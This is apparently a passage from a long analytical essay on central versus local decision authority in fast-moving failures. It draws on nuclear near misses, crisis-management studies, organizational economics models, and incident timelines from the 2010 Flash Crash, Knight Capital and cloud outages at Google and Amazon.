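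### Nuclear alarms and the limits of training

*The Limits of Safety* (Sagan, 1993) examined the records of US nuclear forces, which had less room for error, and found many near misses, some during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. These forces had the discipline, money, backups and intensive training that high reliability researchers considered important for safety.

In one case a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of a wiring error at Volk Field, an air base in Wisconsin, the alarm there sounded as an order to take off. The pilots knew there would be no practice alerts during the crisis, so they concluded that war had begun. Their nuclear-armed fighters were already moving when an officer drove out and flashed his lights to stop them.

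The pilots shared a premise and acted on it consistently, as Weick recommended, but the premise was false that night. Sagan doubted that more training would solve such problems. An organization cannot train for events that nobody has imagined, and it may avoid rehearsing others because they are too dangerous or politically awkward. Its members may also hide their mistakes to protect themselves, so others do not learn from them. The intense military discipline that produces shared premises is also hard to impose on civilians in a democracy.

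None of these weapons exploded by accident. Leveson and her colleagues note that Sagan's cases could be read either as luck or as proof of how well defended the system was. The record alone cannot show which reading is right, because nobody can count how many barriers were still in place each time. But the cases weaken the inference that an organization with a long safe record is sound. The choice of carriers and control rooms as examples depended on that inference.

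### Whether crises centralize decisions

Perrow's argument assumes that the top can respond faster in a tightly coupled system. Many crisis researchers have likewise expected governments to centralize decisions when time is short. Paul 't Hart, Uriel Rosenthal and Alexander Kouzmin questioned that expectation in a 1993 article, reprinted in *Crisis Management* (Boin, 2008). They distinguished decisions that set the course of a response from decisions about carrying it out, and described seven patterns other than centralization, including decentralization, paralysis and deliberate inaction.

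During the Dutch riots of the early 1980s, a police commander who needed reinforcements was supposed to apply through the mayor to the provincial governor, who would consult the Home Office. Because this took too long, commanders called each other directly and got formal permission afterwards.

Belgian police stuck to the chain of command at the Heizel stadium in Brussels in 1985, where fighting before a football match set off a panic that killed 39 people. The violence escalated for 25 minutes. Several officers in that part of the stadium saw how serious it was, but they had no authority to act without orders, could not reach their commander, and were not allowed to contact anyone higher up. The people at the top, who had the authority to act, did not know how serious the violence was.

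Apollo 13 was a less one-sided case. After an explosion on the spacecraft in 1970, managers on the ground still hoped for a Moon landing, while the astronauts, who had felt the jolt, took the danger more seriously. Ground control gradually gave up some of its authority, and the two sides worked out the return together. 't Hart and colleagues thought sharing authority probably took more effort and was less orderly, but allowed the experiments that saved the crew.

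They suggested that how an organization responds to an urgent crisis depends on how it worked beforehand. In a rigid hierarchy, leaders will try to centralize further while people at the scene freeze. In a more flexible organization, people at the scene will act at once, and leaders will let them or avoid taking responsibility. These were hypotheses for later testing, and the cases behind them were illustrations rather than a sample. The same article also mentions Three Mile Island and the Bhopal chemical disaster, where operators improvised but did not limit the damage.

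The cases are still evidence against a simple version of Perrow's first premise. A central order is quick only if information reaches the center quickly and the order gets back in time. At Heizel, a local rule that let any officer call for help would have been faster.

### The right to stop

Some local decisions on a carrier cannot wait for the chain of command. According to Rochlin and his colleagues, even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors might review the decision later, but they did not punish mistakes and often praised sailors who were right.

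Leveson and her colleagues point out that the sailor may stop a landing but may not order one, which limits what looks like a striking case of local authority in a military hierarchy. An aborted landing puts the aircraft back in the air, where it is normally safe, and there is little other traffic around the ship. The sailor therefore doesn't need to know the whole situation. If he stops a landing unnecessarily, the crew loses some time and the aircraft uses some extra fuel, whereas a missed danger could kill people.

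Breaking off a landing is less safe at a busy airport. A pilot who sees an obstacle on the runway should climb away, but Leveson and her colleagues report near misses in which a pilot did so and came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot could not have known about the other aircraft. Leveson and her colleagues still want pilots to have the right to break off a landing, but they want the designers of procedures and runways to keep the escape route clear.

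Within these limits, the right to stop solves Perrow's problem of conflicting commands. When one person says "land" and another says "stop", everyone knows that "stop" prevails. The center can keep all other decisions. But the rule works only if people can reach a safe state without creating another danger. A reactor has no such state immediately after a shutdown, and the routing agent in the database example could not reach one.

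### Which arrangements hold up

The right to stop holds up best against the objections, because it can work even if the sailor doesn't understand the whole system and even if carriers aren't typical. Engineers can check in advance whether a safe state exists. But the right to stop is narrow in scope and doesn't settle what to do after stopping.

The fact that crews switch between kinds of authority is still evidence that people can work under more than one, even though the choice of organizations to study was biased toward successful ones. But nobody has shown that crews switch reliably when the signs of trouble are misleading. Incident command has a similar limit because its structure must grow faster than the emergency.

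Shared premises are the most vulnerable because they can coordinate people in situations that resemble their training but do not help them foresee how one person's decision will interact with another's. Dulac and his colleagues object on these grounds to the carriers' practice of having every sailor "own" a problem until someone able to solve it takes over. They think the practice worked only because the carriers were loosely coupled. In a tightly coupled, complex system, someone who acts alone on a problem may create a worse one elsewhere.

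Local authority failed before the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, but it worked in the rescue, when everyone could see the same ship in the water. Leveson and her colleagues cite an analysis by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, who traced the accident to separate decisions about the ship, the harbour, the cargo, the passengers and the timetable. Each decision could look correct to the people who made it, but none of them knew how their choices would combine. After the ferry capsized, the masters of nearby ships began a rescue without waiting for the government, and the master of the largest vessel coordinated it. 't Hart and his colleagues note that the officials who later gathered in a crisis center had little left to do beyond following events, handling the press and keeping volunteers under control.

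## What economic theory says about the delay of a central decision-maker

At Heizel, the police command was slow because messages did not get through. But a center can be slow even when every message arrives immediately, because someone still has to read the messages and combine them. Economists have calculated how long this must take, using models of processors that can handle only a limited amount of information at a time. The calculation is the same whether the processor is a manager or a machine.

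### How long it takes to combine forty reports

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) treated a firm's managers as information processors with limited capacity. He judged a firm by how many processors it needs and by its delay, the time between receiving information and carrying out the decision. In an emergency, this delay makes up most of the response delay, the time from the first sign of a failure until a corrective instruction takes effect.

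Suppose 40 warehouses each report their stock, and head office needs the total. A manager can add one number to a running total in each cycle, so one manager working alone needs 40 cycles. Eight managers can take five reports each and finish their subtotals after five cycles. In the sixth cycle, four of them each add a colleague's subtotal to their own, which leaves four subtotals. The seventh cycle leaves two, and the eighth produces the total.

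For *P* processors and *N* reports, the shortest possible delay in cycles is

⌊*N*/*P*⌋ + ⌈log₂(*P* + *N* mod *P*)⌉

The first term, *N*/*P* rounded down, is the number of cycles that all the processors spend reading reports. *N* mod *P* is the number of reports left over. The processors then combine these leftovers and their *P* subtotals in pairs, so each cycle at best halves the number of items. The logarithm, rounded up, is the number of cycles this takes.

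| Processors | Cycles spent reading | Cycles spent combining | Total delay for 40 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| 12 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 40 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

Going from one processor to eight saves 32 cycles. Adding four more saves one more cycle, and processors beyond 12 save none, because two subtotals can't be added until both exist. Faster processors shorten each cycle but don't reduce the number of cycles.

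The minimum delay grows slowly as the number of reports increases. With unlimited processors, adding up 40,000 reports would take only 17 cycles, so a large center with fast processors could do it very quickly.

This supports one half of Perrow's case for central authority and weakens the other. Only the center sees the total, as he thought, but it sees the total later than each warehouse sees its own stock. A warehouse manager who is allowed to act on the local stock figure alone doesn't have to wait for reports from the other 39 warehouses. The center can match that speed only by giving its orders in advance, as in a procedures manual, and such orders can't take account of today's reports.

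Addition is also unusually easy to share. Once a manager has a subtotal, nobody needs the separate numbers again. An unexpected interaction is harder to find, because the clue may be that two reports don't fit together, and a summary can hide that. Checking each of 40 reports against every other means comparing 780 pairs. If the trouble comes from four failures together, as at Three Mile Island, there are 91,390 possible groups of four. More processors can share these comparisons, but they must still be able to recognize a dangerous combination. The formula therefore gives the delay for a center that already knows how to combine its reports, and operators in a system accident usually don't.

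### More information or fresher information

In the warehouse example, all the reports arrive together and the stock stays the same while the managers add them up. Usually new reports keep coming in, and the old ones go out of date. Van Zandt and Radner (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, studied an organization that must forecast the total demand of many markets in every period. They mention the clothing company Benetton, which had to follow changing sales at many shops to keep its inventories low.

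They assumed an "iron law of delay", which limits how much recent information can go into any one decision, however many people share the work. If each step combines two items and takes one period, a decision can use at most one figure from the latest period, two from the last two periods and four from the last three, with the limit doubling for each additional period. If the center wants a figure from each of 40 markets, at most 32 can come from the last six periods, so at least eight must be older.

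The center can act on a few fresh figures and ignore the rest, or mix new figures from some markets with old ones from others. For this reason, van Zandt (1999), in *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing as a Model of Organizations*, found that such an organization has no single measure of delay. Adding a layer of subordinates may not help. An earlier version of *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* points out that a manager cannot read current data while reading a subordinate's report.

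How much the center loses by ignoring markets depends on how the markets are related. Suppose they all follow one trend, with random local differences that don't help predict the future. A few recent figures then provide most of the information anyone could have, and a large organization can scale up a small one's forecast without extra work. Van Zandt and Radner proved that if the loss depends on the average error per market, the cost per market of centralizing never rises as the organization grows.

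The result is very different if the markets vary independently, old figures lose their value, and the loss grows with the square of the total error. The center then can't use a figure from one market to forecast another, and as it grows it has to rely on older and older figures for most of its markets. Its average cost approaches that of a center that reads nothing and makes the same forecast every period. If a smaller organization can gain anything by reading its reports, there is a size beyond which splitting up lowers the average cost.

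To confirm that delay was responsible, Van Zandt and Radner compared this center with one that could process any amount of information instantly but might have to pay for the data. With independent markets and the same loss, the second center's average cost did not depend on its size.

They also give a simpler example of how a merger delays decisions. Each firm has two possible projects and must choose the better one. With one administrator per firm, all the firms can decide in a single period. If the firms merge and want the best half of all the projects, the administrators must compare projects from different firms, and some comparisons have to wait for the results of others. The merged firm may choose better projects, but if 1,024 firms merge, choosing takes more than ten periods, however many administrators they employ.

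The economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote in 1934 that every coordinating decision must "pass through a single brain", so a firm cannot expand its capacity to coordinate just by hiring. In Van Zandt and Radner's model, many people can share the work so that no one is overloaded, but it still takes longer when there is more to combine.

Perrow did not use this argument for local authority. He wanted operators to decide because they might understand an interaction that the center could not. Here, they should decide because their information is more current, even if the center would understand it perfectly. *Real-Time Hierarchical Resource Allocation* similarly finds that when a hierarchy divides resources in a changing environment, computation delay can make local decisions worthwhile even without communication costs.

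Such a hierarchy can also combine central and local authority. According to Van Zandt's *Structure and Returns to Scale of Realtime Hierarchical Resource Allocation*, letting lower offices make some decisions allows a hierarchy to grow larger, though delay and administrative costs still limit its size. Perrow's claim that an organization can hardly have both kinds of authority is therefore too strong, at least in this setting. But Van Zandt's lower offices only allocate resources. They do not have to decide whose order to follow when two people disagree about a valve.

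In Van Zandt and Radner's model, how practical a large center is depends on how fast the organization computes compared with how fast its surroundings change. If both become ten times faster, the center is no better off than before. They noted that a 1994 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had linked information technology to smaller firms, even though faster processors ought to make large centers more practical. One explanation they offered is that the technology also speeds up each firm's competitors, so every firm has to keep up with faster change, but they left the question open.

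The model does not cover tight coupling. When Van Zandt and Radner split an organization in two, the halves stop coordinating altogether and neither half's decisions can harm the other, so a clash like the one in the database example cannot occur. They acknowledged that this was a stark view of decentralization.

They also assumed that the statistical pattern behind the data stays the same over time. A failure that nobody has modelled can break that pattern, and then fresh data may not help. At Three Mile Island, for example, the pressurizer reading that misled the operators was up to date.

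### Searching widely when time is short

The discussion so far has assumed that the center knows what to do with its information. In *Speed and Search*, Siggelkow and Rivkin (2005) simulated multi-department firms that still have to find a good course of action, and controlled how turbulent and how complex their environment was. A firm must improve its performance quickly in a turbulent environment and search broadly in a complex one. When the environment is both, the firm has to balance speed against breadth of search.

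Suppose a firm must make ten yes-or-no choices and needs one minute to test each combination. If the choices do not affect each other, the firm can test them one at a time and finish in about ten minutes. If any choice can change the effect of any other, the firm has to test all 1,024 combinations to be sure of finding the best one, which takes about 17 hours.

Two departments could each take five choices and test all 32 combinations of them in about half an hour. But each department has to assume something about the other's choices while it tests its own, so it will miss an improvement that requires both to change something together. A central office could look for such joint changes, but it would need much longer. If the environment changes every hour, the central office will never finish, while the departments will finish in time but may settle on a poor answer.

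Both halves of Perrow's dilemma are recognizable in Siggelkow and Rivkin's simulation, since the need for speed and the need to explore interactions compete for the same time. But the simulation pointed to designs that coped well in each of the three settings, including the one that was both turbulent and complex. Siggelkow and Rivkin offered these findings as hypotheses for others to test. If the hypotheses hold in real firms, turbulence and complexity together call for a compromise, which is a milder conclusion than Perrow's view that no design can satisfy both needs.

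However, a compromise may not be good enough for a reactor. A firm that searches too slowly earns less for a while and can try again, but operators who try the wrong combination of valves may not get another chance. Turbulence also differs from tight coupling. A shop in a turbulent market can keep spare stock, whereas a chemical plant may have no slack even when nothing outside it changes.

Simulations also have trouble with surprises, because programmers must specify in advance how the choices affect each other. A simulation of a firm can produce a combination of choices that its programmers did not expect, but it cannot reveal an interaction they left out, such as a leak through a seal between two rooms.

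### When managers have a reason to exaggerate

In the models of delay, everyone wants the same thing. Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek (2008), in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, removed the delay and gave the managers conflicting interests instead. Their company has two divisions. Each division has its own local conditions, which only its manager can observe, and each needs a decision that suits those conditions. The two decisions also need to be close to each other. The profit of division 1, apart from a constant, is

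−(*d*₁ − *θ*₁)² − *δ*(*d*₁ − *d*₂)²

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two decisions, *θ*₁ is the decision that would suit local conditions best, and *δ* is how much coordination matters compared with adapting to those conditions. Division 2 has a matching formula. Either headquarters hears from both managers and makes both decisions, or the managers exchange messages and each makes one.

Suppose the decisions are about the length of a product. Customers in region 1 want it 10 centimeters longer than the standard model, while those in region 2 prefer the standard. If *δ* is 1, a headquarters that knew these preferences would make the product 6 centimeters longer in region 1 and 4 in region 2. A manager who cares only about region 1 would prefer a length closer to 10 extra centimeters there. If headquarters believed whatever it heard, this manager would claim that customers wanted 15 extra centimeters,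 and headquarters would add 9 in region 1 and 6 in region 2.

Headquarters knows that managers exaggerate and does not take their claims literally, but it still loses information because of the exaggeration. A manager's message reveals only a range in which the true figure lies, and the range is wider for more extreme figures.

The manager has a similar reason to mislead the other manager when they decide separately. The formulas in Alonso and colleagues show what figure a completely self-interested manager would want each listener to believe when the true figure is 10.

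| Importance of coordination (*δ*) | Figure for headquarters | Figure for the other manager |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30 |
| 9 | 19 | about 21 |
| 99 | 19.9 | about 20.1 |

As coordination becomes more important, headquarters gives less weight to each region's particular conditions, so managers exaggerate more when they report to it. When managers make the decisions themselves and report to each other, they exaggerate less, because each has more to lose from a mismatch and is more willing to adjust. Headquarters still gets better information than the managers get from each other, but this advantage shrinks toward zero.

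Local managers, meanwhile, always know their own conditions exactly. Alonso and colleagues found that this advantage can outweigh headquarters' better coordination. Local decisions are better no matter how important coordination is, provided each manager gives less than 17/28 (about 61%) of the weight to their own division's profits and the rest to the other division's. If coordination matters little, local decisions are better even when managers care only about their own division. Headquarters does better only when managers strongly favor their own divisions and coordination is important.

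If the managers care equally about both divisions, the two arrangements do equally well, because everybody tells the truth and would make the same decisions. The model therefore gives no reason to prefer local authority among AI agents that share one goal. Any advantage would have to come from something else, such as fresher information. Agents with separate instructions, such as one to cut costs and another to find room for traffic, may be more like the biased managers.

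The result is also weaker if the divisions are unequal. If one manager decides first, that manager can suit local customers and leave the other to adjust. Whatever the bias, headquarters then does better once coordination is important enough. For any given need for coordination, though, local decisions are still better if the bias is small enough. If one division is much larger than the other, local decisions may not be better even when the bias is small.

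Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical test of these predictions, but they describe companies whose histories fit the predictions. Before 1918, General Motors paid each division manager a share of that division's profits, however badly the company as a whole was doing. The company later set up committees where divisions could exchange information, and tied bonuses to the profits of both the division and the company. Its long-time president, Alfred Sloan, thought the bonuses were almost as important as the committees in making decentralization work. Since General Motors made both changes, its success does not show how much either would have achieved alone.

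The model is evidence against the idea that activities which must fit together always need a central authority. It is weaker evidence against Perrow's first premise, because *δ* measures how much harm a mismatch does, and tight coupling also means there is little time or slack to correct one. The two managers can exchange messages before either acts, but the operators of a failing reactor may not be able to.

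They also know exactly how their decisions affect each other, which makes them more willing to listen as coordination becomes more important. The agents in the database example did not know how their decisions affected each other. Even if they had been honest and shared one goal, neither would have known that there was anything to tell the other.

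## Markets, networks and warehouses controlled at machine speed

In a stock market, thousands of programs buy and sell without knowing what the others are about to do, much like the agents in the database example. In a large computer network, one central program often plans for every part. Both arrangements have failed faster than people could follow, and regulators and operators have published timelines of the failures. The programs followed fixed rules and were not AI agents, but their owners also had to settle who makes decisions when there is little time.

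### The crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the main US share indexes fell 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and securities markets, reconstructs the crash.

The Flash Crash began in the market for the E-Mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Europe's debt crisis had unsettled traders, and standing offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Officials identified the company as Waddell & Reed, according to a New York Times article quoted in *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

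The program set its selling pace at 9% of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went. It sold 75,000 contracts in twenty minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had worked partly by hand and used programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours to sell.

The rule created a feedback loop. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They hold only a small stock, so they soon sold again, often to each other. Each resale added to the trading volume, which made the selling program sell faster. If traders exchange 10,000 contracts in one minute, the program sells about 900 in the next. If the fast traders then resell contracts to each other until volume reaches 40,000 a minute, the program sells 3,600, even though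 there are no new buyers.

Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price fell about 3%. In 14 seconds shortly after 2:45, the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and offers to buy dropped below 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash* that the exchange built the safeguard to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. During the halt, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through. The exchange then reopened the market with an auction, as it does every morning.

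The price steadied and began to rise before the selling program stopped at about 2:51, so the program's end did not start the recovery. Buyers might have come back anyway at such low prices, and we can't tell from one crash how long that would have taken. Still, the safeguard responded to the price alone, so it could act before anyone found out what was wrong.

The selling program was also only one cause of the crash. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, less than half of what long-term investors as a group had sold. Kirilenko and colleagues, who had a record of every E-Mini transaction, found that the fast traders responded to price changes during the crash as they had on the three days before. The fast traders and other middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. As in the database example, programs that followed their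 usual rules did harm in combination.

### When every firm pauses on its own

A second crisis hit individual stocks just as the E-Mini was recovering. Many trading firms had built pauses into their own programs so that staff could check what was happening after a large price move. The staff had to consider whether the prices were errors, whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they had not yet heard about.

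Pausing was a sensible precaution for each firm, but when many paused together, buyers disappeared while sell orders kept arriving. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold and their staff could follow only some of the stocks.

Some sell orders were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder offers that dealers post far from the market price because they must always quote a price. More than 20,000 trades went through at least 60% away from the 2:40 prices, some at a penny and some at $100,000. The exchanges and the brokers' regulator cancelled these trades after the market closed.

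The exchange's halt stopped buyers and sellers at the same time and let them resume at the same time. A firm could stop only its own trading, which left everyone else with fewer trading partners. A pause meant to protect a whole market therefore needs someone with authority over the whole market, although that authority can be as narrow as the sailor's right to stop a landing. Chilton called for standard "deep breath mechanisms" of this kind in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, and the SEC announced automatic halts for every stock in the S&P 500.

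### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker involved in about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a mistake in its own software. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how it happened. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

Knight used eight servers to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July it installed new software on them for a trading program that the New York Stock Exchange would launch on August 1. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. The missed server still held an old routine called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a marker that had once switched on Power Peg, and the marker still switched it on in that server.

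Power Peg was supposed to stop once it had traded as many shares as the customer wanted. But in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted those shares to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg. When the market opened, the eighth server started sending orders without a working check for when to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or nearly 1,500 a second.

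Senior staff saw the unwanted shares pile up as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not display the firm's limits, gave inaccurate figures when trading was heavy, and could not block orders. Before the opening, Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error with Power Peg. Nobody acted on the emails, because Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

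Engineers tried to fix the problem while the servers were still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers that worked. This increased the losses, because incoming orders still carried the marker and now switched on Power Peg on those servers too. Returning to an earlier version is a standard remedy for faulty software, but Knight reverted only the software and not the orders sent to it.

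Knight could have contained the failure without understanding it. A cap on the firm's total exposure would have blocked further orders automatically, and someone with permission to disconnect the servers could have prevented most of the trades by doing so at 9:35. The SEC faulted Knight for having no such cap and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

### Google's B4 network

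Google chose central control for B4, the private network that links its data centers around the world. *B4* (Jain, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) describes the network's first three years. In an ordinary network, each router calculates routes from information that neighboring routers send it, and operators leave most of each link's capacity unused in case of failures or sudden demand. In B4, a central controller collects information about demand between all the sites, divides the traffic among several paths and gives important traffic priority. The controller could run many links at close to full capacity.

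Suppose two sites are connected by a direct link and a detour, each of which can carry 10 units of traffic. The sites need to exchange 8 units of urgent traffic and 12 units of backup copies. If every router prefers the direct link, the routers send 20 units over a link that can carry 10. A central controller can put the urgent traffic and 2 units of copies on the direct link and send the other 10 units of copies by the detour, so both links are full and nothing is lost. If the detour fails, the controller holds back 10 units of copies, and the urgent traffic still gets through.

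The links in this example have no spare capacity, but the network still has slack because the backup copies can wait. Much of B4's traffic could wait too. Google also controlled both the network and the programs that used it, so it could measure demand and slow a program down at the source. A telephone company that carries other people's calls has much less of this slack.

Google's engineers kept ordinary routing running underneath the controller, so they could switch off central traffic control with what they called a "big red button" and let traffic follow the shortest path. They judged their own system a success, and no outside group tested it. It still had one substantial outage, which started when a new switch was given the same identification number as an existing one. The controller had a good model of how traffic fills links, but that model didn't help with duplicate identification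 numbers.

### A policy copied worldwide within seconds

The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025, began in a system that also combined local operation with central instructions. Google Cloud rents computing services to other companies. A program called Service Control checks a customer's permissions and quotas before Google Cloud carries out the customer's request. Every region runs its own copy of the program, but quotas apply worldwide, so a policy entered in one region reaches all the others almost at once.

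Google's incident report, which its customer Ventrata reposted in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the outage to a quota check that Google had added two weeks earlier. Google had installed the software region by region as a precaution, but the faulty code never ran during the rollout because no policy used the check yet. Knight's staged installation had failed in the same way. Knight had added its software to a few servers a day from July 27, but the orders that triggered the fault did not arrive until August 1.

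On June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the system, and copies reached every region within seconds. Service Control could not handle the blanks, so in every region it crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Engineers were working on the problem within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. They had an off switch for the new check, but it wasn't ready until about 25 minutes after the start, and they didn't finish applying it everywhere until minute 40. Diagnosis took at most a quarter of that time. A decision-maker that understood the fault instantly would still have had to prepare the correction and get it to every region.

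During recovery, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once in the largest regions that they overloaded the database they all needed. Programs can avoid such a surge by waiting a random time before each retry, and longer after each failure, but Service Control did not do this. Engineers had to slow the restarts, and one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

Google's page for announcing outages ran on the same infrastructure and failed too, so customers waited about an hour for the first notice. Some customers also lost the monitoring tools that would have alerted them.

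Google promised to copy such data in steps, with time to catch errors, even where the business wants it to be consistent worldwide at once. It also promised to let requests through if a check malfunctioned. A customer might then exceed a quota for a while, but that does much less damage than refusing everyone's requests.

### Address records at Amazon

Amazon Web Services had a longer outage in October 2025, the one Vaccaro cited as a case of two programs that both worked correctly. But AWS's own *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1)* calls their interaction a latent defect.

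DynamoDB is a database service on which many of Amazon's other services depend. To reach it, a program looks up DynamoDB's name in DNS, the internet's address system, and receives the addresses of machines that can answer. Because machines are added and removed, Amazon automated the updates to these DNS records. A central program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the machines that should receive traffic. Three programs called Enactors, each in a separate location, install the plans independently so that a failure at one location does not halt the updates.

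With invented plan numbers, the failure went like this:

1. Enactor A confirms that plan 101 is newer than the one in use. It starts to install plan 101 but runs into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner writes many more plans, and Enactor B quickly installs plan 150 at every address.
3. Enactor A reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region. It relies on its earlier check and replaces plan 150 with plan 101.
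4. Enactor B cleans up old plans. It deletes plan 101 as long out of date, and the addresses in that plan disappear with it.

DynamoDB's main address record for Northern Virginia was now empty, and no Enactor could install a new plan because the system was in an inconsistent state. Programs that tried to open a new connection could not find the database, although it was still working.

Enactor A's check was correct when it was made, but as in the models of delay, the information went out of date before Enactor A acted on it. Amazon had added independent Enactors to make the system more reliable, but they also made the clash possible, which supports the complaint by Dulac and colleagues that redundancy adds complexity.

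The record became empty at 11:48 p.m. on October 19. Engineers found the cause after 50 minutes and restored all the records at 2:25 a.m. By then the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management program needs DynamoDB to renew a "lease" on each physical machine, which it must do every few minutes. Many leases expired. Virtual servers already running stayed healthy, but Amazon could not start new ones on machines without a lease.

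When DynamoDB came back, the management program tried to renew so many leases that new ones expired before it finished, so it put them back in the queue and made no progress. Nobody had written a procedure for this. After several attempts, engineers limited the incoming work, restarted some of the machines that ran the program, and had restored all the leases by 5:28 a.m.

New virtual servers then started before their network settings had arrived. Automatic health checks removed some of them from service as faulty and put them back when the next check succeeded. This switching back and forth overloaded the health checks and took working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removals, which ended the connection errors. Amazon's services did not return to normal until the afternoon, more than 14 hours after the first failure.

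### A backup with the same blind spot

Copies of a program can also fail without interfering with each other. On October 20, 2026, a Google data center in the UK lost power even though it had two mains supplies, batteries, diesel generators and two controllers to start them. According to Google Cloud, staff had disconnected one mains supply for repairs when a fault in an underground cable cut the other.

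The controllers measured the voltage on the part of the disconnected line that was still live, up to the open switch. Both ran the same logic and used the same sensors, so both detected a normal supply and neither started the generators. This was a common-mode failure, and the reading was as misleading as the valve light at Three Mile Island.

The batteries ran down within minutes. Staff tried to switch the building to another supply through the controllers, but the controllers blocked the transfer because of the same false reading. The people on site then made the transfer to a standby supply themselves, and power returned about an hour after the cable fault. This is good evidence for local authority, since the staff could tell that the building had lost power, which the automatic system could not detect.

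The power failure affected only one of the region's three zones, but the errors spread to the others. Customers' programs moved to the neighbouring zones automatically, and so many arrived at once that they used up the available capacity. After the power came back, engineers checked the storage systems and then let traffic return gradually. Most customers had service again about six hours after their machines shut down.

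### Replanning the paths of a thousand robots

Warehouse robots are a more favorable case for a central planner. In *Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding in Large-Scale Warehouses*, Li, Tinka and colleagues (2021) studied robots that move between the squares of a grid and receive a new destination whenever they reach the old one. Planning every complete path in advance would waste much of the computation, because new destinations would soon make the paths obsolete.

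Their method, rolling-horizon collision resolution, plans a route for every robot but rules out collisions only for the next few steps. Suppose the planner looks 10 steps ahead and replans every 5. It finds routes free of collisions for 10 steps, the robots carry out the first 5, and the planner starts again from their new positions. The planner must look at least as far ahead as the time between plans, or robots would reach steps it had not checked.

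Only two kinds of collision are possible on the grid. Two robots can try to enter the same square at the same time, or two neighbours can try to swap squares. A thousand robots form 499,500 pairs, so over 10 steps there are just under 10 million possible collisions. A computer can look for them by recording which squares are taken at each step. The operators of a failing plant cannot do this, because nobody has told them which combinations are dangerous.

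Li and colleagues found good routes for up to 1,000 simulated robots, which filled nearly 39% of the free squares. Such a crowded floor is tightly coupled, in Perrow's terms, because it has little slack and one stopped robot soon blocks others. But it is hardly complex, because the robots affect each other only in ways that the planner can check. Perrow thought central authority suited systems of this kind, so the result fits his chart and is not a counterexample to the dilemma. The same is true of B4, at least for the flow of traffic.

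Planning only a few steps ahead can also leave robots stuck. Two robots that meet in a narrow aisle may both stand still, because backing out would bring neither closer to its destination within those few steps. If nothing changes, the next plan will keep them there. Li and colleagues dealt with this by having the planner look further ahead when too few robots were making progress.

The simulation also left out problems that might occur on a real warehouse floor, such as a dropped parcel or a robot whose wheels slip, leaving it away from the position in the planner's records. A robot with its own sensor can stop in front of an obstacle without instructions from the planner. Stopping is usually safe in a warehouse, and the planner can route the other robots around the blockage as soon as it receives the stopped robot's position.

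### Pauses, staged changes and the last good state

In each of the failures, fast programs did damage until a person or a rule restricted them.

| Failure | Who held authority | How fast it spread | How long the response took | What stopped the damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-Mini, 2010 | Many separate trading programs | A fall of more than 5% in four and a half minutes | Halt about 13 minutes after the large sale began | A five-second halt for everyone |
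| Knight Capital, 2012 | One firm's order software | Nearly 1,500 trades a second | About 45 minutes | Knight stopped sending orders |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Central policy, applied in each region | Worldwide within seconds | 40 minutes, and longer in large regions | An off switch and slower restarts |
| Amazon, October 2025 | A central planner and three independent installers | New connections failed immediately | Over 2.5 hours for the records, over 14 for everything | Manual repair and limits on incoming work |
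| Google's UK data center, 2026 | Two controllers with the same logic | Power gone within about seven minutes | About an hour for power, about six for most services | Manual transfer and a gradual return of traffic |

Failures spread quickly whether or not control was central. Google Cloud updated every region quickly to keep quotas consistent, so the faulty policy also reached every region quickly. The trading programs had no common planner, but each sale affected all of them through the shared market. Pausing, making changes in stages and running on the last good state all restore some of the slack that speed had removed.

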